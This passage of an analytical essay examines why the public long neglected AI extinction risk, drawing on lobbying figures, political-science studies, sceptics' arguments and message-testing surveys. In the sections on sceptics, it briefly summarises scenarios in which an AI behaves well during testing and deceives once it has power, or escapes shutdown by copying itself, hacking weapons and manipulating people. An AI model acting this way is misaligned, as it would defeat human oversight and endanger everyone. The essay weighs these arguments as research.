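The claim about rich opponents starts from the unequal ownership of shares. In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% of American households held 50.9% of company shares and mutual funds, worth nearly $33 trillion, while the bottom half held 0.6%, according to Federal Reserve figures reported in International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). The next-richest 9% held another $24.0 trillion, or about 37% of the total, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 90th to 99th Wealth Percentiles* (2026). Together, the richest tenth held roughly 88%. These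 figures exclude shares in retirement accounts, as Liverance (2026) notes in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5 American Families*, and ownership would probably look somewhat less unequal if those shares were included.

The holdings of that next-richest 9% were worth $12.6 trillion at the end of 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, so they nearly doubled in three and a half years. The increase includes gains in companies of every kind, new purchases and inflation, but CBS News attributes much of the stock market's strength in 2025 to investment in AI. Osmonbekov (2026), in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, reports that the fortunes of the richest 0.1% had more than doubled since 2019, while those of the rest of the top 1% had grown by 68%.

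The boom also reached more ordinary savers than earlier ones. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the height of the internet boom in 2000.

Most wealthy shareholders have little reason to resist AI regulation and little power to do so. A dentist with $2 million in an index fund has gained a good deal from AI, but a single AI law would change the fund's value only slightly, and the dentist has no more influence over that law than anyone else who writes to a legislator. AI companies have the concentrated interest, so the claim depends on what they do.

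### Lobbying and access

Technology companies spend a lot more on lobbying than they used to. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* calculates that Washington lobbying firms earned a record of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google the biggest spenders. In the first quarter of 2026, six technology companies together employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). In the same three months, 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence Operations* (2026).

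Lobbying spending rose again in the summer. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, added up the filings of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The three companies spent about $7.5 million in that quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

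These totals overlap and sometimes disagree. The second-quarter figures in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) add up to $4.4 million for the same three companies, whereas POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million. Company totals also cover all of a company's lobbying, which for a firm like Meta includes many subjects unrelated to extinction, but they leave out advertising, grants to think tanks and money for elections.

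Lobbying totals also don't show which side the money was on. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists AI safety standards and export controls among the main subjects of that lobbying. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight. It also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He is right that the industry has far more to spend than its critics, but "all" is an exaggeration given Anthropic's lobbying alone.

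Companies also get more meetings with officials. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in the European Union, counted 97 meetings about AI between senior European Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and 1 with academics. Google alone had 10. Some of this imbalance is natural, since regulators have to ask companies how their products work. That December, EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which put duties on the makers of the most capable models, although lawmakers later delayed and trimmed parts of it. Industry's access did not prevent the law, but may have weakened it.

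The timing of AI companies' lobbying is a serious problem for the view that it caused the long neglect. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Before that, hardly anyone had proposed laws against AI existential risk, so the industry had little to resist. Lobbying reached its highest level in the third quarter of 2026, when public attention surged. The companies were probably reacting to criticism that their lobbying had failed to prevent.

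Lobbyists may persuade a senator to drop a bill, but that doesn't explain why so few people searched for "AI extinction" in 2023. That year the heads of the largest AI companies signed the statement on extinction, which helped publicise the danger. The influence of rich opponents therefore explains the shortage of laws since about 2023 much better than the shortage of public attention.

### Whose preferences become policy

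The power of money is hard to measure, even on laws. The best-known attempt is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in US policy, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each question, they estimated the views of people in the middle of the income scale and at the 90th percentile, and recorded the positions of powerful interest groups.

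Average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each seemed to influence government policy when Gilens and Page looked at them separately. When they put all three into one statistical model, the coefficient was 0.03 for average citizens, 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Support among average citizens therefore made almost no difference once the other two were held constant. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people favoured and about 45% of those that four in five favoured.

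Critics doubt that the data can separate the two groups' influence so cleanly, because average and affluent Americans mostly wanted the same things. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir ran simulations in which the method badly underestimated the influence of average citizens, and he noted that the model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time.

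Gilens and Page anticipated part of this objection. They accept that average citizens often get the policies they want, but argue that this happens because affluent people want them too. In their view, a group has no real influence if it wins only when someone more powerful agrees with it. The near-even split on the 185 questions is harder for them to explain, though many of those disagreements were small, so the questions may not be a good test of who wins a serious conflict.

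The study provides little evidence about AI billionaires, because its affluent households, at the 90th percentile of income, earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars, far less than the founder of an AI company. Most such households probably favoured safety standards for AI companies, as most Americans did in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll. If average and affluent Americans agreed, the study's result for interest groups is the relevant one here.

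For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the side with more money often failed to get what it wanted. Rich and poor groups tended to end up on the same side, and most of the time policy stayed as it was. This favors people who want to prevent a law over people who want a new one. Until recently the United States had almost no rules on advanced AI, so companies that opposed such rules only had to keep things as they were.

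If elites have the most influence on issues of low salience, money also matters more when voters aren't paying attention. Public inattention would then have been partly a cause of the industry's influence, and the claim about rich opponents would need another explanation for why the public was inattentive to begin with.

### The rich would die too

Shareholders and chief executives can have a financial reason to oppose limits on AI even though extinction would kill them too. Suppose an owner would gain $1 billion from a year without limits and values their own life at $10 billion. If they care only about themselves, they will prefer the money as long as that year adds less than ten percentage points to the risk of extinction.

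An owner has even less reason to hold back alone. If one company paused while its competitors continued, the risk might fall by a tenth of a percentage point. That reduction would be worth $10 million to this owner, but the pause would cost them $1 billion. The owners face their own collective action problem, although Olson would expect a handful of companies to solve it more easily than millions of citizens. The companies could, for instance, ask for a law that bound them all.

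People also tend to doubt a danger when admitting it would hurt their own interests. A commenter on the forum post about the commons recalls that smokers and employees of tobacco companies were less likely than others to believe that smoking was dangerous. Competition adds to the problem because, as Shulman and Thornley point out, when several developers must decide whether to deploy a risky system, those who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to go ahead. The industry can therefore act recklessly even if nobody in it would knowingly trade human survival for profit.

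The objection therefore refutes the crudest form of the claim about rich opponents, in which wealthy people understand the danger and choose money anyway. It doesn't rule out owners who think the danger is small or that their own restraint would change nothing.

It weakens the claim about missing backers more. Another commenter argued that someone who does more than their share to prevent extinction still benefits enormously if the effort succeeds, unlike a herder who keeps fewer cows while the neighbours keep more. A third replied that the expected personal reward is negative after accounting for the small chance of success. That is right about a selfish letter writer but can be wrong about a billionaire. If a billionaire values their own life at $10 billion, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth $100 million to them. A $10 million campaign would pay for itself if it had better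 than a one-in-ten chance of achieving that cut. Such a person fits Olson's description of a member who gains enough to pay for the whole group.

### Who has paid for safety work

Some very rich people have funded work on AI risk. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research in 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded the field for many years. The largest donor has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had given more than $300 million to AI safety by 2023. Tallinn and Moskovitz also invested in the AI company Anthropic in 2021, so they stood to profit from the technology they were worried about.

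Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That is about ten times what the company spent on lobbying in the second quarter of the year. Other AI investors put much more into the same elections through a rival super PAC (a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Sceptics suspect that Anthropic supports rules it could meet more easily than its competitors, which is related to the charge that its warnings are marketing. If they are right, safety rules do have a concentrated beneficiary, and Anthropic's donation would fit the theory.

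Preventing extinction does find backers, but it may still get much less money than it would if everyone who benefited paid a share. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, estimated in 2025 that about 500 people worked on the non-technical side of AI safety, which includes policy and campaigning, in roughly 45 organisations. By that year the United Nations climate negotiations had admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers, some of them business groups.

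Climate change also exposes a weakness in the theory, because both claims about money apply to it as much as to AI, yet it acquired a worldwide movement. A stable climate is a public good, and oil and coal companies have had strong reasons to lobby against protecting it. But climate campaigners started decades earlier, had floods and heatwaves to point to, and eventually gained allies in the solar and wind industries. Money may explain why both causes have struggled to get laws passed, but it can't explain why climate change became so much better known.

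Donors' choices explain part of the difference. Most of the money for AI safety went to research, and among people working on US AI policy, researchers outnumbered advocates by roughly 3.6 to 1. The Center for AI Policy, one of the few groups that lobbied Congress about catastrophic risk, ran out of money in 2025. Donors were cautious because advocacy can turn an issue into a partisan fight or produce a bad law that is hard to repeal, while a failed research project only wastes the grant. In 2022, when Grace urged people who feared advanced AI to consider slowing it down, she was arguing against a common view in her own community. So for years the people most willing to fund AI safety were not trying to reach the public, and free riding has little to do with that.

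### Shared benefits and foreign rivals

AI companies reject the idea that they are protecting the wealthy at everyone else's expense, and argue that cheaper services, better medicine and faster science will benefit nearly everyone. Economic history gives them some support. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that most of the rest went to consumers. If AI follows this pattern, share ownership is a poor guide to who gains, just as a patient saved by a new drug gains more than most of the drugmaker's shareholders.

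This weakens one part of the claim about rich opponents, that the gains go largely to the wealthy. It doesn't weaken the other part, that companies pay to resist limits, because future patients are as unorganised as future victims and the companies speak for them. It also moves AI rules towards the majoritarian category in Wilson's table, since the public would bear some of the losses from slower progress. Public opinion should then carry more weight, and polls show that most Americans were willing to accept those losses.

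The companies also argue that limits would hand the lead to rivals. OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and in Washington companies mention China most often as the rival. A federal law could bind every American company at once, but not Chinese ones. This puts governments in the same position as the owners. All of them might be safer if everyone slowed down, but each fears being the only one to do it. Shulman and Thornley expect such competition to make both companies and countries cut corners.

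A lawmaker who sincerely believes the argument about China will vote against limits even if no lobbyist calls. This makes it hard to tell how much of the inaction in Congress the industry paid for, which weakens the evidence for the claim about rich opponents. Rivalry with China fits the claim about missing backers better, because safety from extinction is a public good among countries as well as among people, and each government can hope that another will provide it. But the rivalry gave voters no reason to ignore the subject, and one might have expected it to interest them.

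## The view that the case deserved no more attention than it got

Many AI researchers and campaigners think voters and journalists heard an implausible claim and gave it about as much time as it deserved. If they are right, the lack of attention needs no more explanation than the small audience for warnings of an alien invasion. People who attribute the neglect of AI risk to psychology, a difficult argument, low virality or a lack of money all assume that the public should have paid more attention.

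Some of these sceptics argue that the evidence for the danger is weak, others that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI already does, and others that AI companies spread the warnings for their own benefit. Only the first argument bears directly on whether the danger is real, since a true warning can also be distracting or self-serving.

### Whether the scenario is plausible

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (July 2023), accept that a rogue AI could in principle kill everyone, but consider it extremely unlikely. The four are AI researchers, and one is a vice-president at Google. They point out that the more intelligent species doesn't always survive. When plants spread in the Late Devonian period, they changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, including many that were more intelligent than plants.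 A species wipes out another by competing for the same resources, hunting it or altering its environment, and they think none of these applies to AI. People supply AI systems with electricity, chips and cables, so even a superintelligence (an AI better than people at almost any mental task) would have a reason to keep people alive.

That reason would disappear only if machines could run the mines, shipping, chip factories and power stations by themselves. Robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, and Richards and colleagues expect that people could stop at each step towards such an economy.

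*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restates this reasoning as premises and a conclusion. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints, such as building it, automating the economy, giving it access to weapons and failing to switch it off. People can intervene at every checkpoint, and therefore they can prevent the catastrophe.

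Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would help. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems, manipulate people and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to shut it down. This reply relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence, which already includes superhuman planning and persuasion, so it won't move anyone who doubts that such a system can exist. Their objection to the earliest checkpoint, not building the thing, is stronger. People would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance, and every developer would have to hold back. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company agreed. (Uuk works for the institute, but the companies' refusal is not in dispute.)

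Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed sceptical position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to change society as electricity did, over decades and under human control. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system that much power, because organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work well. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it.

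This answer is persuasive about systems that fail openly, but less so about a system that behaves well during testing and badly once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining a model's inner workings, using other AI to catch it lying and protecting the systems it might attack. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that such controls are enough if the system's own goals are wrong. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people's ability to detect deception will improve faster than AI's ability to deceive.

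### Probabilities without a foundation

Sceptics also object to numerical estimates of the risk. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI risk have neither similar past events nor a precise model to work from, so they give personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. In September 2026, for example, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) considers complete extinction so unlikely that it isn't worth discussing.

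Differences this large can reverse the conclusion. In their case for prevention, Shulman and Thornley assumed a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe over a century. On their other assumptions, that gives an American about a 0.6% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly six times the risk from car accidents. If the chance over the century is 0.1% instead, the ten-year risk falls to about 0.006%, roughly one-eighteenth of the risk from car accidents. Ignoring AI existential risk is reckless if the first estimate is right and fairly sensible if the second is, and nobody can show which is closer to the truth.

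But a lack of good estimates doesn't make the risk small. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment (an advanced AI acting against its makers' intentions) a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Astronomers observed it more closely until they could rule out a collision. The comparison supports studying AI risk further rather than ignoring it.

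Richards and colleagues compare the argument for making AI extinction a global priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a tiny chance of it outweighs every other problem. Müller and Spielkamp make a similar complaint in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. They argue that multiplying a 1% chance by countless future generations makes the rights of people alive today look trivial. This is a good objection to some philosophical arguments for caring about extinction, but it doesn't apply to Shulman and Thornley's argument, which counts only people alive today and assigns no infinite losses.

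*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) treats the lack of a disaster as evidence. It argues that after 60 years of AI research, nobody has seen AI rapidly improve itself or scheme against people, so everyone should now think a catastrophe less likely. How much less depends on how likely a real danger was to show signs by now. Someone might start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. If a real danger had a 90% chance of showing itself by 2025, seeing nothing should cut that estimate to about 1% (0.01 ÷ 0.91). If the chance was only 20%, the estimate should fall to about 8% (0.08 ÷ 0.98). The second case is closer to what most people who warn about AI expected, because for most of those 60 years no system could have done AI research or deceived anyone. The paper's data also end in 2025. By September 2026 even Lambert saw AI tools contributing to AI research, though he expected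 them to contribute far less than the companies' staff believed.

His reasons are that AI's abilities are uneven and that people remain a bottleneck. Models had become superhuman at parts of mathematics and software engineering, he writes, but still had serious weaknesses in intuition and creativity. People still had to decide how to build models and divide an organisation's resources. He concedes that many of the researchers he disagrees with had forecast AI's progress better than he had. Their record makes their forecasts harder to dismiss, though it doesn't prove them right about extinction.

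### Disasters short of extinction

Lambert thinks AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological disasters are worth debating, and calls it harmful to dismiss the whole subject because neither has happened yet. Other sceptics also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting by itself.

Swoboda and colleagues call one version of this view the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI can threaten human survival only if people are careless, greedy or malicious. Society already has good reasons to guard against these failings, so it has little need to spend much on studying an AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that someone may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most. If a defender counted every possible cause of disaster as a human failing, the advice to reduce human failings would be too vague to use.

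In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor oppose trying to prevent misuse by keeping powerful AI out of most people's hands. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society more resilient, for instance by screening orders for synthetic biology products and helping hospitals, schools and power grids find flaws in their software.

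They also complain that the US government has done little of this, because it requires Congress and many agencies to work together. So some leading sceptics defend the neglect of rogue superintelligence but think that misuse, another route to extinction that people had warned about, has received too little attention.

### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

The journal *Nature* told its readers in June 2023 to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Many critics agreed, pointing to biased decisions, surveillance, disinformation and lost jobs. Some ethicists added that talk of doomsday also drew attention away from AI's possible benefits and from threats to humanity unrelated to AI. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee in Britain concluded that apocalyptic fears were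 exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it could not rule out a catastrophe. In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Albergotti (2026) repeated the charge in September 2026, but named the economic and social upheaval from AI as the neglected danger.

Richards and colleagues argue that existential risk competes with present harms for the limited time of legislators and researchers. Rules designed for one danger can also worsen another. For example, banning the free release of AI models might help keep a superintelligence under control but could also strengthen monopolies and make AI less transparent.

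Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for either. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than warnings of extinction do. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and job losses. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed several California bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk. Attention to one danger can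 also increase attention to another. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to *Nature* and other critics, argues that people can care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

Figures from 2023 mostly support Swoboda and colleagues. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the warnings that spring. A simple statistical model linked greater interest in existential risk to slightly less interest in copyright, but for most of the topics and critics it covered, any effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Funding also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, after a five-year grant of $0.57 million in 2021. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. These figures don't rule out a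 later effect, because grants take months to arrange, and they don't show what the campaigners would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

News coverage doesn't suggest that extinction crowded out other subjects either, since the articles that Allaham and colleagues examined mostly stressed tangible harms.

The best evidence about ordinary people comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants saw five news headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines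 in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter.

Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not make people consistently less worried about immediate harms, and in the first study people rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing those harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggested distraction. But that result just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests, and in the larger third study the difference was 0.11 points in the other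 direction.

A few headlines influence people much less than months of news coverage, and participants could rate every danger highly, whereas politicians and editors have to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding and regulation. The clearest sign of distraction among officials is the Bletchley Park summit of 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Its organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

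The distraction argument also fits the history poorly. If the public barely searched for or read about extinction before 2026, the subject can't have taken much public attention from anything else. The critics may be right that it distracted a few ministers, donors and researchers, but that would mean these people gave it too much attention, and it wouldn't explain why everyone else ignored it.

### Whether the warnings are advertising

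Suspicion that AI companies talk about extinction to sell their products grew in September 2026, after a resignation at Anthropic put the subject in the headlines. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) describes the threat of an apocalypse as a way to misdirect opposition and regulation. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) notes that the warnings came just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

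Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026) gives the fullest account of what the companies might gain. He argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men who build things the rest of us can't understand. In his view, a warning that the product could end the world adds to their prestige, because only a genius could make something so dangerous. It also makes them the natural experts to consult, so journalists ask them how likely extinction is rather than whether the question makes sense.

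Müller and Spielkamp describe another benefit that the warnings may bring to AI companies. A distant catastrophe doesn't threaten this year's profits. If AI stays under control, the company makes money, and if it doesn't, the money will no longer matter to anyone. Talking about the danger therefore costs a company much less than accepting liability for harm its products do now. OpenAI's behaviour fits this quite well, since its chief executive signed the statement on extinction in 2023 and the company opposed SB 1047 in 2024.

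But frightening people is an odd way to win customers or avoid regulation. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. They consider it risky for an AI company to do the opposite, because worried voters and politicians are likely to demand more rules. By September 2026 critics were using the warnings against the companies, as in Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies slow their most advanced research, and acknowledged that researchers understood only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) criticised him for not going far enough.

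The size of these drawbacks and benefits is mostly unknown. The polls of September 2026 found strong support for safety standards and little trust in the people who run AI companies, but they didn't measure how much the warnings had contributed to either. Prestige is even harder to measure. A sizeable minority in Politico's poll thought the warnings were marketing, so the warnings had not convinced everyone that the companies were honest.

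The industry has also never agreed on the message, which is some evidence against the idea that the warnings are a sales technique. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, dismissed the predictions as speculative, and a Google vice-president co-wrote the essay that called the risk an illusion. *Inside the labs, the doom consensus cracks* (Linford, 2026) cites a BBC report in which staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind called the extinction warnings vague.

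Many of the people giving the warnings have little to sell. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

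Even some hostile critics think the companies' staff are sincere, and accuse them of deluding themselves rather than lying to customers. Lambert describes people at the leading companies as working with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls the extinction claim preposterous and blames the atmosphere inside the companies. Ball's account also allows for sincerity, because he thinks the industry has come to believe its own myth. But that makes his theory difficult to test, since both sincere and cynical warnings would support it.

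Opponents can also question the sceptics' motives. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Arguments about motives don't show whether AI is dangerous. But the suspicion that warnings are marketing may still help explain the neglect, because it gives people a reason to ignore them even if they are correct.

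### What the sceptics' view leaves unexplained

If the sceptics are right about the evidence, the public was right to give AI risk little attention, and that needs no further explanation. People had limited time and spent it on concerns such as rent, wars and hospitals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the related point that, in charity and policy, doubts about the main argument for AI risk make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive. On the sceptics' view, a campaign that made extinction from AI a leading issue would have made people's priorities worse.

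Some evidence suggests that the public broadly shared the sceptics' view. In Hoes and Gilardi's third study, from June 2024, participants thought AI was both less likely and less able to cause a catastrophe than to cause immediate harm. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, the most common response among people who rejected the statement on extinction was that other problems mattered more.

However, 70% of US voters agreed with that statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, in a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 people cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). If these voters had considered the case and found it weak, we would expect them to have disagreed. The sceptics' view explains why someone who isn't worried does nothing, but not why people who said they were worried gave the matter so little priority.

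Many of these respondents may only have been agreeing with the pollster, but that wouldn't show that they had judged the evidence. So few people looked the subject up that hardly any can have considered automated economies, deceptive models or the lack of a reference class before deciding to ignore it. They may have been right to ignore it, but largely by luck, and that wouldn't explain why they never looked into it.

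Public attention also doesn't seem to have followed the strength of the arguments. Ball, who rejects the warnings, says the claims that alarmed people in September 2026 were "nothing new". AI had become more capable by then, which gave people a better reason to listen, but the public had ignored much the same case for years and then took it up within days.

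## Does explaining the danger change minds and move people to act?

If people neglected AI existential risk mainly because they couldn't follow the argument, a good explanation should change what they believe and then what they do. If they neglected it because the danger seemed too distant or they had too little to gain by acting, they would agree with the explanation and behave as before. Researchers and campaigners gathered the evidence on this between late 2024 and August 2026, before public attention surged.

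A poll from early summer 2026 suggests that believing AI will cause human extinction does very little by itself to make people prioritize the issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, about 2% both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction (2 ÷ 27), hardly more than the 6% among voters in general. Because of rounding, the true share could be between about 4% and 11%, but even 11% would be very low.

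Still, some of these voters may have expected extinction to be centuries away, and many had probably never heard the argument for it. A poll also can't show what happens when someone's belief changes. To find that out, researchers have to give people a message or an explanation and see how they respond.

### The Seismic message test

On 20 and 21 October 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed 1,063 people online to test which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Trippenbach and colleagues used 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

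They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. This is easier than ranking all 18 messages, and it stops people from rating everything as very important.

The simplest version of the method scores a message by taking the number of times people picked it as best, subtracting the number of times they picked it as worst, and dividing the result by the number of times it appeared. Each message in this test appeared about 3,540 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18). If people picked a message as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times, it would score 600 ÷ 3,540, or about 0.17. A message picked equally often as best and worst would score zero.

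Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did very well, and those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest score. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups but came fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so the claim in the paper's abstract that it was the lowest "across all demographics" is overstated.

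For some themes, the wording of a single message affected the score. Mental health scored badly largely because of one line about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that line, the theme's average was zero. Extinction might also have scored better or worse with three other sentences. The researchers, who campaign on the subject, chose the messages themselves, and a weak set on extinction would have favoured the strategy they recommend.

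Respondents choose one best and one worst message in each question, so the scores of all 18 messages add up to roughly zero. Some theme therefore has to come last, whether every message would move people to protest or none would. The test shows that Americans found other messages more compelling than those about extinction, but not that the extinction messages had no effect. It also didn't measure action, since respondents only said what would make them act. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

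The average can also hide a committed minority. If 5% of American adults found extinction the most compelling theme and everyone else ranked it last, it would finish at the bottom but could still appeal to about 13 million people. Weapons of mass destruction, which are one way AI might cause extinction, scored better as a theme. This suggests that people respond more to a specific means of killing than to the general idea that everyone might die, though Trippenbach and colleagues think worries about global security at the time raised the score.

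Nobody can explain a six-step argument in a slogan either. The result fits the view that people neglect distant dangers, but it is weak evidence about whether they would act if someone explained the danger properly.

### An hour of explanation at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University about why advanced AI could cause extinction. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of the university's physics department, who raised objections, such as asking whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing and so may understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

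Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies continued largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys with answers the researchers could match.

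The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, and of the 35 who changed, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

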